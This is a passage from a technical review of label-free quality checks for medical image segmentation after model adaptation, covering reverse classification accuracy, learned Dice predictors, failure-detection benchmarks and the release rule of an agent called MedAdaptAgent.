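Post-DAE had learned from mostly normal lungs. When Larrazabal and colleagues gave it the air-only masks, it moved them significantly closer to the whole-lung masks. In the most extreme cases, where a large part of a lung was missing, it could not fully rebuild the normal outline.

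Filling in the hidden lung is useful if the hospital wants to measure the whole organ. If the hospital wants only the air-filled part, the correct mask will differ from its restored version and receive a low plausibility score, while an update that wrongly filled in the missing lung would score higher. Such errors would be most likely at a hospital whose patients are sicker than those in the training data. Including diseased organs when setting the rules or training the autoencoder should reduce these false alarms, but it also widens the range of shapes the check accepts.

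Shape is even harder to check for lesions, because a patient can have one tumor or several, of almost any size and outline. The correct mask for a tumor with a necrotic center may also have a hole. Rules about holes and the number of pieces would therefore reject correct masks, and an autoencoder would have no regular shape to learn. Larrazabal and colleagues warn against relying on their method for lesions, and Pal and Awate say the same of theirs.

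Karani and colleagues (2022) found that none of the earlier test-time methods they compared improved lesion segmentation, and several made it worse. Their new method matches the distributions of the network's internal features to those from the training images, without considering the shape of the mask. It substantially improved lesion segmentation, but for healthy tissue an earlier method designed specifically for segmentation still did best on most datasets.

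## Reverse classification accuracy: predicting Dice without a reference mask

A shape check ignores the scan, so it can pass a well-formed outline that does not fit the patient. Reverse classification accuracy (RCA) uses both the scan and the mask to estimate the mask's Dice score. It tests how well the mask carries over to other scans that experts have already outlined. A hospital could compute this estimate for masks from the unadapted and adapted models and keep the model with the higher estimate.

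### How the estimate works

Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, proposed these steps:

1. Segment the new scan with the model under test.
2. Treat the predicted mask as correct, and train a "reverse segmenter" on this one scan and mask.
3. Apply the reverse segmenter to a set of reference scans that have expert masks.
4. Compute Dice between its output and the expert mask for each reference scan.
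5. Take the highest of these scores as the estimate for the original mask.

If the reverse segmenter scores 0.55, 0.71 and 0.88 on three reference scans, the estimated Dice is the highest score, 0.88. The average would be too low, because a segmenter trained on a single example works only on patients who resemble that example. It should therefore score well on at least one reference scan if the mask it learned from was correct, and badly on all of them if the mask was wrong.

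The reverse segmenter can be a random forest, a small neural network, or image registration, which warps one scan until its anatomy lines up with another's and applies the same warp to the mask.

### When a mask's quality does not transfer

RCA sometimes overestimates the Dice of a poor mask because the mask transfers well to other scans. Valindria and colleagues found this with the bladder, which is very bright on one of the MRI sequences they used. Even a poor bladder mask seemed to contain enough bright voxels for the reverse segmenter to learn what a bladder looks like and outline it properly on another scan.

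A reverse segmenter trained on a good mask can also perform badly on the reference scans, and this is the greater danger at a new hospital. If the reference scans come from another scanner, the segmenter learns the new scanner's intensities and is then applied to scans with different ones. It may fail on every reference scan even if the original mask was perfect.

In *Automated quality control in image segmentation*, Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the reference scans must represent the new ones. They argue that a model trained on the reference scans would also perform badly on very different data, so a low estimate would be correct. That is reasonable for an unadapted model, but recalibration is meant to make the model work on such data. After a successful update, RCA could give a low estimate for a good mask. Comparing the model before and after recalibration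 would still be valid only if RCA underestimated Dice for both versions by about the same amount.

### The first test, on whole-body MRI

Valindria and colleagues used scans of 35 healthy volunteers in which experts had outlined 15 structures, including the liver, kidneys, lungs and spine. They segmented every structure with three methods and estimated the Dice of each result with three kinds of reverse segmenter. The reference scans came from the same study. The table gives the range over the three segmentation methods. Its last column shows how often RCA put a mask in the right category (Dice below 0.6, from 0.6 to 0.8, or at least 0.8).

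| Reverse segmenter | Mean error in Dice | Correlation with true Dice | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 0.051–0.067 | 0.96–0.97 | 81–89% |
| Random forest | 0.120–0.168 | 0.83–0.88 | 62–78% |
| Small neural network | 0.209–0.252 | 0.72–0.77 | 59–69% |

Registration was clearly the best. Some of its estimates matched the true Dice trivially, because both were zero when a segmentation method found no adrenal gland. Without these cases, its mean error was 0.052 to 0.072. The neural network did poorly because one scan contains too few voxels of a small organ to learn from.

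Valindria and colleagues also corrected the estimates with a regression fitted to scans with known Dice. For one combination that used the random forest, the correction cut the mean error from 0.168 to 0.065, which means that much of the original error was consistent enough to correct. They warn that the correction may not hold on new data.

### The UK Biobank heart scans

Robinson and colleagues applied the registration version to heart MRI, using 100 reference scans from Hammersmith Hospital in London. They reversed the direction of the registration to map the expert masks onto the new scan. They then compared these masks with the predicted mask. They called a mask poor if its Dice was below 0.7.

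Robinson and colleagues' best-known figure, 99% accuracy in separating good masks from poor ones, comes from 400 masks of 100 scans, which were from the same hospital collection as the reference scans. They segmented each scan four times with a random forest, which they weakened to different degrees to produce masks of varying quality.

They then tested RCA on 4,805 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Experts had drawn masks by hand for all of these scans, and 900 also had masks from a modern neural network. The table treats the heart as a single structure.

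| Test | Poor masks | Poor masks rated good | Good masks | Good masks rated poor | Mean error in Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammersmith, random forest | 171 | 5 | 229 | 0 | 0.029 |
| UK Biobank, random forest | 589 | 146 | 4,216 | 77 | 0.035 |
| UK Biobank, neural network | 0 | – | 900 | 2 | 0.089 |

Overall accuracy on the 4,805 UK Biobank scans was still 95%, but a rule that called every mask good would have reached 88%. RCA missed 25% of the poor masks, compared with 3% in the Hammersmith test. One likely reason is that the UK Biobank scans had 8 mm slices, while the reference scans had 2 mm slices. The two tests also used different mixes of good and poor masks, so the change of site may not explain the whole increase in missed masks. RCA did better when Robinson and colleagues defined a poor mask as one with a mean boundary error of more than 2 mm, catching 2,429 of 2,497.

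RCA was least accurate on the neural network's masks, which are the closest to what a hospital would have. For the heart muscle alone, the mean error was 0.268, and RCA underestimated Dice so badly that it put only 5% of the masks on the correct side of the 0.7 threshold. The muscle is a thin ring, so a small registration error removes much of the overlap.

In a final experiment, Robinson and colleagues ran RCA on 7,250 UK Biobank scans without expert masks. A clinical expert had scored each automatic segmentation from 0 to 6 after inspecting three slices. RCA's estimates broadly agreed with these scores, and it flagged at least one visibly bad mask that the expert had given a 5. This test provides little evidence about failures, because 92% of the scans scored 5 or 6 and only 42 scored 0.

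All the UK Biobank scans followed one imaging protocol, so the results show that RCA can find bad masks in a large, uniform collection. They don't show what happens when the scanner changes and the reference scans stay the same.

### Faster estimates, with intervals

Registration to 100 reference scans took about 11 minutes per mask. In *ConfIC-RCA*, Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues (2025) replaced registration with in-context segmentation, in which a network uses an example image and its mask as a guide to segment another image, without any training. They tried UniverSeg, built for medical images, and SAM 2, a general model for images and video that treats the example and the reference scan as two frames of a video.

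RCA can also use different reference images for each case. A separate network turns every image into a list of numbers, and RCA uses only the reference images whose numbers are most similar to those of the new image. In tests on chest X-rays and liver CT, this gave better estimates than the same number of randomly chosen references. With eight references, UniverSeg took 0.37 seconds per image and SAM 2 took 0.70, compared with about a minute for registration. Their estimates were about as accurate as those from registration across ten datasets, and much more accurate on irregular shapes. On cell nuclei in tissue images, where registration failed completely, SAM 2's estimates correlated with true Dice at about 0.76.

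Retrieval should help at a new hospital if the reference collection includes scans from a similar machine. Otherwise, even the most similar reference may be a poor match.

Cosarinsky and colleagues also replaced the single estimate with an interval, using a technique called conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set of images with both predicted and expert masks:

1. For each calibration mask, compute the RCA scores on all its reference images, and find their 30th and 90th percentiles.
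2. Measure how far the true Dice lies above the upper percentile or below the lower one. The value is negative if it lies between them.
3. Find the value q that about 90% of these distances do not exceed.
4. For a new mask, compute the same two percentiles and widen the range by q at each end.

The percentiles are lopsided because RCA tends to underestimate Dice. If the new mask's percentiles are 0.75 and 0.88 and q is 0.03, the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.91.

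### What the coverage guarantee assumes

In theory, at least 90% of such intervals contain the true Dice. The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, as they are when all are drawn at random from the same pool. The new case's distance is then equally likely to have any rank among the calibration distances, so it has about a 90% chance of being no larger than q.

A new scanner breaks this assumption. Suppose the mask in the example has a true Dice of 0.90, but on the new scanner the percentiles of its RCA scores fall to 0.60 and 0.75. The interval becomes 0.57 to 0.78, which excludes the true value. Cosarinsky and colleagues name scanner changes as a remaining limitation. Recalibration can break the assumption even on the same scanner, because the calibration masks came from the unadapted model and the adapted model may make different kinds of errors.

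Coverage fell below its target in several of the paper's tests, even though the calibration and test images came from the same datasets. The table summarizes the ten datasets.

| Reverse segmenter | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage | Datasets below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 82.1% | 94.8% | 4 |
| UniverSeg | 85.1% | 95.5% | 3 |
| Registration | 82.0% | 96.1% | 4 |

Cosarinsky and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to differences within the datasets. In a simulation where the cases really were exchangeable, coverage exceeded 90%.

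In a further experiment on liver CT, the intervals had an average width of 0.12 and only 54% coverage with 200 calibration masks, and an average width of 0.19 and 81% coverage with 800. A small calibration set cannot explain such low coverage, because the guarantee holds on average for any size if the cases are exchangeable. It is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where SAM 2 reached 90.5% coverage on the same liver collection with 273 calibration masks.

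### Networks that predict Dice directly

Another approach is to learn the relationship between a mask and its Dice from examples. In *Quality control-driven deep ensemble for accountable automated segmentation of cardiac magnetic resonance*, Gonzales, Ibáñez and colleagues (2023) segmented the heart muscle with six U-Nets of different depths and combined their masks by voting to get more candidates. They computed the Dice between every pair of candidates. A linear regression for each candidate then predicted its true Dice from these pairwise scores, and the system returned the candidate with the highest predicted Dice.

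The mean error of the predicted Dice was 0.043, about half of RCA's error on the UK Biobank network masks. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and Gonzales and colleagues fitted and tested their regressions on patients from the same group of studies. Their system classified 95.1% of masks correctly as good or poor, again with a threshold of 0.7. The percentages they report imply that only 30 of the 618 final masks were poor, so calling every mask good would have given the same accuracy. They also imply that the system rated 23 of those 30 poor masks as good.

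The system also chose among masks of the same image, which is close to what a hospital needs. The chosen masks had a mean Dice of 0.845, the same as the deepest U-Net used alone. Choosing the mask with the highest predicted Dice favors masks whose Dice the regression overestimated, which may have cancelled the benefit of having more candidates.

Senbi, Huang and colleagues had more success with this kind of choice in *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images* (2024). Their network, EvanySeg, takes an image and a mask and predicts Dice directly. They trained it on 619,044 image-mask pairs and used it to choose among the masks of three segmentation models. It picked the best mask for about 91% of thyroid ultrasound images and 77% of abdominal CT slices. Mean Dice rose from 0.846 for the best single model to 0.852 on ultrasound, and from 0.892 to 0.906 on CT.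 These gains were about 60% of what perfect choices would have brought.

However, the choice was often easy. On ultrasound, the other two models had a mean Dice of about 0.52, far below the best model's. Senbi and colleagues acknowledge that EvanySeg can misrank masks with similar scores.

The training method may contribute to this problem. *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge* (2026) reports that training on squared error alone pulls predictions toward the most common Dice scores, which would shrink the difference between two masks' predicted scores. Its method also penalizes ranking a pair of masks in the wrong order. The pairs show the same or similar organs, but a version for hospitals could pair two masks of the same scan.

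Learned predictors also need to work on data from new sites. *QCResUNet* (2024), which predicts the quality of brain tumor masks, generalized well to external datasets. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (2025) reports mean errors of 0.08 for the spleen and 0.13 for the liver on a CT collection outside its training data.

### Can an estimator tell two masks of one scan apart?

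Wang and colleagues found on heart scans that adaptation can make most cases worse while mean Dice stays almost the same. An estimator may therefore have to be accurate on individual cases. Suppose adaptation changes the Dice of one case by 0.006. An estimator with a mean error of 0.043 can detect that change only if its error is nearly the same on the masks from before and after adaptation.

Let σ be the typical error of one estimate and ρ the correlation between the errors for the two masks. The typical error of the estimated change is then

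σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

Gonzales and colleagues report a spread that implies a σ of about 0.06. The rates in the table are calculated rather than measured. They show how often the estimator would get the direction of a change right if its errors were normally distributed and favored neither model.

| Correlation of the two errors | Typical error of the estimated change | Right direction, change of 0.006 | Right direction, change of 0.05 |
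|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 53% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 59% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 76% | over 99% |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 99% | over 99% |

The correlation may well be high because, in Robinson and colleagues' version of RCA, registration depends only on the scans, so the estimator compares both masks with the same 100 transferred expert masks. If the same reference gives the highest Dice for both, the estimate ranks the masks correctly whenever that reference is accurate on the pixels where they disagree. But small updates mostly change pixels at an organ's edge, where a slight registration error matters most.

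Taking the highest score can also hide a real difference between two masks. Suppose an organ covers 100 pixels, and registration produces three nested outlines of 85, 95 and 105 pixels. A correct mask best matches the largest outline, with a Dice of 0.976. A mask that has shrunk to 80 pixels, inside the true outline, best matches the smallest, with a Dice of 0.970. The estimates differ by only 0.006, although the true scores are 1 and 0.889. Using the same reference for both masks would avoid this, but the result would depend on choosing an accurate reference.

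### Masks from before and after adaptation

No published test appears to have used RCA or a learned Dice predictor to score the same scans before and after adaptation, so their missed-harm rates are unknown. Related studies use quality estimates for other purposes. *Domain Adaptation for MRI Organ Segmentation using Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2018) used RCA to select scans from a new dataset for expert labeling. *Test-time Adaptation of Pelvic Bone Segmentation Models via Dynamic Reliability-Guided* (2026) uses a dropout-based quality score as part of the adaptation, as TEGDA does, so the score could not serve as an independent check.

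The closest evidence comes from *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection*, which compares masks before and after adaptation on colonoscopy images and aerial photographs. Its rule accepts an adapted mask only if no possible true outline could make the new mask's Dice more than 0.01 lower than the old one's, and it does this without estimating Dice.

An entropy-minimizing update raised mean Dice from 0.343 to 0.368 on 1,000 colonoscopy images from an outside dataset, tested with three networks under five image conditions. It also lowered Dice by more than 0.01 in 2,224 of the 15,000 evaluations. The rule prevented all of these losses, but it also rejected 7,770 updates that would have raised Dice by more than 0.001, and almost none of the average gain remained.

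Recomputing the normalization statistics alone had a much larger effect, raising mean Dice by 0.075 on these images, by 0.105 on colonoscopy images from the networks' own dataset and by 0.186 on the aerial photographs. The study did not test its rule on this recalibration alone, but the rule rejected every update that combined recomputed statistics with a further adaptation step. A Dice estimator with an error of 0.04 might detect gains of this size. But these gains came from weak networks, mostly on artificially degraded images, and a good clinical model would have less room to improve.

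A hospital that recalibrates once for all its patients could also average the estimates over many scans. If errors are independent across scans, averaging over 100 scans would reduce the typical error of the estimated change from 0.085 to 0.0085, even if the errors on each scan's two masks were unrelated. *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (2025) extends this approach by estimating performance for a group of images at once. Averaging does not remove a bias toward one of the models, though. If recalibration makes masks smoother and the estimator overestimates Dice for smooth masks, the average will favor the recalibrated model regardless of the number of scans.

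## Finding failed segmentations on scans from other scanners and datasets

Comparing two masks of the same scan requires a very precise quality estimate. Sorting many scans by how likely the model is to have segmented them badly is easier, and it lets experts review the doubtful ones. Researchers have tested this task, called failure detection, extensively on scans from new scanners and hospitals.

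### Six datasets with familiar and shifted scans

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compares failure-detection scores on six public datasets. Most of the test sets mix scans that resemble the training data with scans that differ from it.

| Dataset | Training scans | Familiar test scans | Shifted test scans | What shifts |
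|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor, single MRI slices | 939 | 313 | 1,252 | Artificial corruptions |
| Brain tumor, MRI | 235 | 50 | 50 | More low-grade tumors |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 60 | 390 | Scanner vendor |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 6 | 86 | Institution |
| COVID-19 lesions, CT | 160 | 39 | 70 | Institution |
| Kidney tumor, CT | 367 | 122 | 0 | Nothing |

A scan's familiarity was a poor guide to the quality of its mask. Median Dice on familiar scans was usually around 0.9, but the networks failed on several familiar COVID-19 and kidney scans. They also segmented some shifted scans well.

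One of the scores measures how far a scan's internal features lie from those of the training scans. It was the best at recognizing shifted scans on most datasets that had them, but not among the best at finding bad masks. At a new hospital, such a score might flag nearly every scan because they are all unfamiliar.

### Measuring how well a score ranks scans

Zenk and colleagues define a scan's risk as 1 minus its Dice score. They use the failure-detection score to rank scans from safest to riskiest, then compute the mean risk of the safest scan, the safest two, and so on. The average of these means is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Lower is better.

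Suppose four scans have risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and a score ranks them in that order, safest first. The mean risk is 0.10 for the first scan, 0.15 for the first two, 0.20 for the first three and 0.35 for all four. AURC is the average of these four means, 0.20. If the score instead ranks the failed scan, with risk 0.8, as the safest and keeps the others in order, AURC is 0.49. Random ordering gives 0.35 on average.

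*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes AURC for giving too much weight to a single confident failure like this one, but a hospital worried about silent failures may not mind.

AURC also falls when the masks improve, so Zenk and colleagues warn that a fair comparison of two scores must use the same segmentation model.

### Combining voxel uncertainties into one score

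A segmentation network gives an entropy for every voxel, but failure detection needs one number per scan. The simplest choice is the mean over all voxels, but it depends heavily on the size of the object, because even a good mask is uncertain along its edge and large objects have more edge.

Mean entropy over a whole scan can rank a good mask as riskier than a failed one. Suppose two scans have a million voxels each, and entropy is zero except where stated. In the first, the model segments a large tumor well, and 20,000 edge voxels have an entropy of 0.5, so the mean is 0.01. In the second, the model mostly misses a small tumor, and 1,000 voxels have an entropy of 0.6, so the mean is only 0.0006.

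Zenk and colleagues tried several alternatives:

- the mean after removing a band of voxels along the predicted boundary;
- the least confident small patch in the scan;
- a random forest that predicts Dice from five simple features, including the mean confidence in the predicted object and the number of pieces in the mask;
- a similar forest that uses a large set of texture and shape measurements.

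They also tested pairwise Dice, which does not use voxel entropies. Five networks trained with different random seeds each segment the scan, and the score is the average Dice over the ten possible pairs of masks. Dice ignores voxels that both masks label as background, so a large background does not raise the score when the networks disagree about a small tumor.

The table gives AURC for four combinations. The last three columns use an ensemble of five networks and share the same masks, so differences among them come only from the ranking.

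| Dataset | Single network, mean entropy | Ensemble, mean entropy | Ensemble, simple-feature forest | Ensemble, pairwise Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor, slices | 0.151 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| Brain tumor | 0.201 | 0.166 | 0.115 | 0.105 |
| Heart | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Prostate | 0.273 | 0.234 | 0.365 | 0.230 |
| COVID-19 lesions | 0.365 | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.240 |
| Kidney tumor | 0.161 | 0.143 | 0.104 | 0.084 |

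Pairwise Dice was best on every dataset. On kidney tumors, its rank correlation with true Dice was 0.75, compared with zero for the ensemble's mean entropy. The forest came close on five datasets but ranked the prostate scans almost at random, possibly because it had so few training scans.

Pairwise Dice between dropout masks needs only one network and ranked a close second overall, with AURC values 0.005 to 0.018 higher than the ensemble's.

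Zenk and colleagues also rebuilt the shape model of Liu and colleagues, which scores a mask without using the scan. The rank correlation between its scores and true Dice was 0.65 on the prostate, 0.14 on the heart and −0.22 on brain tumors, which is in line with the earlier warnings about lesions.

Other studies support the two main findings. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining pixel uncertainties on ten medical and non-medical test sets, and the plain mean ranked lowest for failure detection. The best method averaged only the most uncertain pixels, taking as many as the predicted object contained. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) reports that severe blur raised disagreement among three brain-tumor networks by about 31% but barely changed the confidence of a single network.

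### Failures among the scans rated safest

Zenk and colleagues do not report how many failed scans each score would have let through. The closest measure they give is AURC, which reflects the mean Dice of the accepted scans, averaged over all possible cut-offs. With pairwise Dice as the score, that average was about 0.92 on kidney tumors and 0.76 on COVID-19 lesions. The COVID-19 figure may be low partly because the institutions outlined lesions differently.

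Pairwise Dice misses some failures because the networks make the same mistake. In one kidney scan, the ensemble's members wrongly agreed on masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney.

Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT-Seg*, segmented up to 126 structures on CT and MRI scans from outside collections and counted a structure as failed if its Dice was below 0.7. Disagreement among five networks identified failures with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for one network's entropy. For one network design on MRI, entropy had an AUROC of 0.60, lower than the 0.85 from treating smaller structures as riskier.

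A hospital whose experts reviewed the 20% most uncertain structures would have caught 75% of the failures from one network design and 81% from the other. These percentages exclude structures that the networks missed completely (75 for the first design and 88 for the second), because a structure with no predicted voxels has no uncertainty score.

### Recognizing a difficult site

Pooling scans from several sites can make a failure-detection score look better than it is. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, trained networks on prostate scans from one site and tested them on five others. Mean Dice ranged from 0.18 at one site to 0.89 at another. A score that reflected only the site would therefore rank the pooled scans fairly well, but it wouldn't help a hospital rank its own scans.

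Joham and colleagues therefore also ranked the scans within each site and measured how much the AURC exceeded that of a perfect ranking. On the prostate, the average excess was 0.037 for pairwise Dice and 0.022 for reverse classification accuracy with registration. The sites had only 12 to 30 scans each, so which of the two scores is better is uncertain. Two scores that used the whole image and not the mask looked better in the pooled ranking than within sites.

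The benchmark by Zenk and colleagues pools the same five prostate sites with a few familiar scans. Large differences between sites may explain why mean entropy did almost as well as pairwise Dice there.

### Replacing a scan's feature statistics

Training an ensemble takes a lot of compute, and a hospital may receive only one network. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, July 2026) proposes a score that needs only one network and some stored statistics from its training scans. The paper tests the score on gliomas, a type of brain tumor.

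Their network has an encoder, which turns the scan into features at five levels of detail, and a decoder, which turns the features into a mask. The score works as follows:

1. Segment the scan normally.
2. At each of the five levels, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel over all positions in the scan.
3. Replace them with the mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′ of a training scan, called the donor.
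4. Run the unchanged decoder on the altered features to get a new mask.
5. Repeat with three more donors, chosen to differ from one another.
6. Average the Dice between the new masks and the original over the donors and three tumor regions, and subtract the result from 1.

In step 3, each feature value F becomes

σ′ · (F − μ) / σ + μ′

This is the batch-normalization formula, with the scan's own statistics replacing the stored ones and the donor's standard deviation and mean used as the scale and shift. The operation is therefore closely related to recalibration, but recalibration usually computes statistics over many scans and keeps the new predictions. Le and colleagues use one scan at a time and need the altered masks only for the score.

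In the earlier liver example, the new scanner gave the channel a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 30, and the network marked everything as liver. A donor with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 restores the original values. The mask changes a lot, so the scan correctly ranks as risky.

In that case the replacement repairs the mask, but it could also damage a good one. If a channel's mean is high because the patient has a large tumor, the replacement would remove useful information, as recalibration can. The score would be high in both cases because it measures only how much the mask changes.

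Le and colleagues confirmed that the statistics mix information about the scanner and the patient. Simple classifiers using only the statistics predicted the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.49 (chance is 0.17) and the tumor's grade with 0.77.

### How well the glioma score found failures

The scans came from two datasets, BraTS 2020, collected at several hospitals, and UTSW, collected at one medical center in Texas. Le and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They tested the BraTS networks on 357 UTSW scans, but the tests within a single dataset had only 74 and 71 scans. They counted the 20% of scans with the lowest Dice in each test as failures.

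They compared their score with three others: entropy inside the predicted tumor, disagreement between masks of transformed copies of the scan, and disagreement among three networks. They also averaged each scan's rank by their score with its rank by entropy. The table gives AUROC, with the training dataset named first. The last column is calculated from the share of failures that experts caught when they reviewed the riskiest 20% of scans according to each score, averaged over the four tests.

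| Score | BraTS to BraTS | BraTS to UTSW | UTSW to BraTS | UTSW to UTSW | Failures among the safest 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.871 | 0.807 | 0.760 | 0.905 | 11% |
| Transformed copies | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.790 | 0.857 | 9% |
| Three networks | 0.930 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.852 | 9% |
| Replaced statistics | 0.932 | 0.893 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 9% |
| Replaced statistics and entropy | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.920 | 8% |

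Replacing the statistics worked better than entropy when the dataset changed, but worse when a UTSW network segmented UTSW scans. The combined score had the highest average AUROC, 0.891, compared with 0.872 for the three networks.

That lead is uncertain. Le and colleagues chose the combination using the same data and say that it needs independent validation. In the largest test, from BraTS to UTSW, the three networks did about as well as the combination. The smaller tests contained only about 15 failures each, and the 95% interval for the combined score from UTSW to BraTS ran from 0.69 to 0.93.

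The combined score caught 67% of the failures, so a third would have gone unreviewed. In every 100 scans, six or seven failures would remain among the 80 rated safest, compared with 16 if the hospital chose scans for review at random. Defining failures as the worst 20% also makes the figures hard to interpret clinically. Some "failures" in an easy test may have been acceptable masks, and a difficult test may have had many bad masks outside the worst 20%.

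### Ranking scans and comparing models

All these experiments rank scans that the same model or ensemble has segmented. A hospital judging an update has to compare two models on the same scans, and a score can do the first task perfectly and fail at the second. Here is an invented example in which a higher score means a safer mask:

| Scan | Dice, unadapted | Score, unadapted | Dice, adapted | Score, adapted |
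|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

For each model, the score ranks the four scans in the same order as Dice. But the adapted model has the higher score and the lower Dice on every scan, so the hospital would choose the worse model whether it compared averages or decided scan by scan. Across all eight masks, the rank correlation between score and Dice is still 0.83, because the scans differ from one another much more than the two models do.

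AUROC and AURC cannot detect this problem because they depend only on how a model's scores rank the scans. Adding 0.1 to all of one model's scores leaves that ranking unchanged, but it can reverse the comparison with another model.

Adaptation could plausibly cause such a shift, for example if entropy minimization pushed every member of an ensemble toward the same class.

The glioma score has a similar weakness. Recalibration brings a site's feature statistics closer to those of the training scans, so replacing them with the training statistics afterwards should change the masks less. The score would probably improve even if the masks did not. Le and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a network to be insensitive to the replacement. The network's masks were not consistently better, and the score became worse at finding its failures.

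Neither benchmark tested recalibration, and the 3D networks that Zenk and colleagues used had no stored statistics to recompute.

In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) compare models directly. They consider quality scores for individual images unsuitable for choosing among models, so they instead add noise to the images or switch off some of the network's features, measure how much of each mask stays the same, and take the median over all images. Their rankings correlated strongly with true performance on microscope images, including for models adapted without labels.

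This is closer to what a hospital needs, but a strong correlation across many models does not guarantee the right choice between two similar ones, such as a network before and after recalibration. A model that draws the same wrong outline every time would also get a high score.

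## A release rule that combines signals: MedAdaptAgent

Each signal so far gives a hospital a number, but the hospital still has to decide whether to release the adapted model or keep the original. MedAdaptAgent, the October 2026 system by Gu and colleagues, automates that decision. A language model plans and runs adaptation experiments on a model the hospital supplies, and separate fixed rules determine whether any result may replace the original. For segmentation without labels, the candidates are recalibration, Tent, SAR and EATA. The rule for choosing among them combines entropy, two simple measurements of the mask and a visual comparison.

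### How the rule scores an update

The rule starts with the mean entropy H, the share f of the image that the mask covers (the foreground fraction) and the number n of separate pieces, or components, in the mask. It combines them into a score:

q = 0.50 · max(0, 1 − H) + 0.35 · [1 − min(1, |f − f₀| / (4 · max(f₀, 0.05)))] + 0.15 / (1 + max(0, n − 2))

Here f₀ is the expected foreground fraction. The entropy term makes up half of the maximum score of 1. The foreground term falls as the mask becomes larger or smaller than expected. The last term gives full credit for one or two components, half for three and a third for four.

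The rule then compares the two models. It subtracts the unadapted model's q from the adapted model's to get Δq, and computes

z = Δq + v − 0.02 · min(2, |log(f / fᵤ)|) − 0.01 · min(2, |log(n / nᵤ)|)

where fᵤ and nᵤ are the unadapted model's foreground fraction and component count. The last two terms penalize large changes in either direction.

The term v comes from GPT-5.2, used here as a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. For each of up to six images, it compares the two models' masks drawn over the image. If it picks the adapted model in a share p of the comparisons, v is 0.20 · (p − 0.5), which ranges from −0.10 to +0.10. If the system cannot draw the masks, v is −0.05, the same as if p were 0.25.

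An update is eligible for release if it meets all of these conditions:

- Δq is not negative.
- z is at least 0.03.
- The foreground fraction is between 0.2 and 4 times the expected one.
- The mask is neither empty nor severely fragmented.

If the system has diagnosed what Gu and colleagues call a semantic shift, p must also be at least 0.67. Four votes out of six (0.667) fall just short if that threshold is applied exactly. When several candidates are eligible, the system proposes the one with the highest z.

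### An update that depends on the visual comparison

Suppose the expected foreground fraction is 0.10. The unadapted model's mask matches it, and the adapted model's mask is smaller but more confident.

| | Unadapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Foreground fraction | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Components | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy term | 0.400 | 0.475 |
| Foreground term | 0.350 | 0.315 |
| Component term | 0.150 | 0.150 |
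| q | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Δq is 0.04, and the penalty for the change in size is 0.02 × 0.51, or about 0.01. Without a visual comparison, z is 0.04 − 0.05 − 0.01 = −0.02, so the rule rejects the update. If GPT-5.2 picks the adapted mask on four of the six images, z is 0.04 + 0.033 − 0.01 = 0.063, and the update passes. With three of six, z is 0.0298, just below the threshold.

The three measurements cannot determine which mask is better in this case. If the organ covers 0.10 of the image and the old mask was perfect, a new mask that lies inside it has a Dice of 0.75. If this patient's organ is smaller than usual and the new mask is perfect, the old mask has a Dice of 0.75. Entropy, foreground fraction and component count are the same in both cases. The structural limits do not help either, because they allow any foreground fraction from 0.02 to 0.40.

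A large enough fall in entropy can override the visual comparison, although Gu and colleagues describe the rule as a consensus. If entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and the other measurements stay the same, Δq is 0.125. The update then passes even if GPT-5.2 selects the adapted mask for only one of six images. Tent can cause such a fall by making the model confident in wrong predictions.

When entropy is low from the start, the visual comparison matters more than the change in entropy. On heart scans like those in the 2026 cardiac study, a further fall in entropy could add only about 0.01 to q, so the visual comparison would determine the outcome in nearly every case where the mask kept its size.

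### Ten transfers without labels

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on ten transfers, each with a U-Net trained on one dataset and applied to another. The table gives Dice for the unadapted model and two of the four candidates. Its last column shows which model the rule kept.

| Transfer | Unadapted | Recalibrated | Tent | Model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, new hospital | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.791 | Unadapted |
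| Retinal images, new source | 0.744 | 0.483 | 0.796 | Tent |
| Liver, CT to MRI | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.237 | Unadapted |
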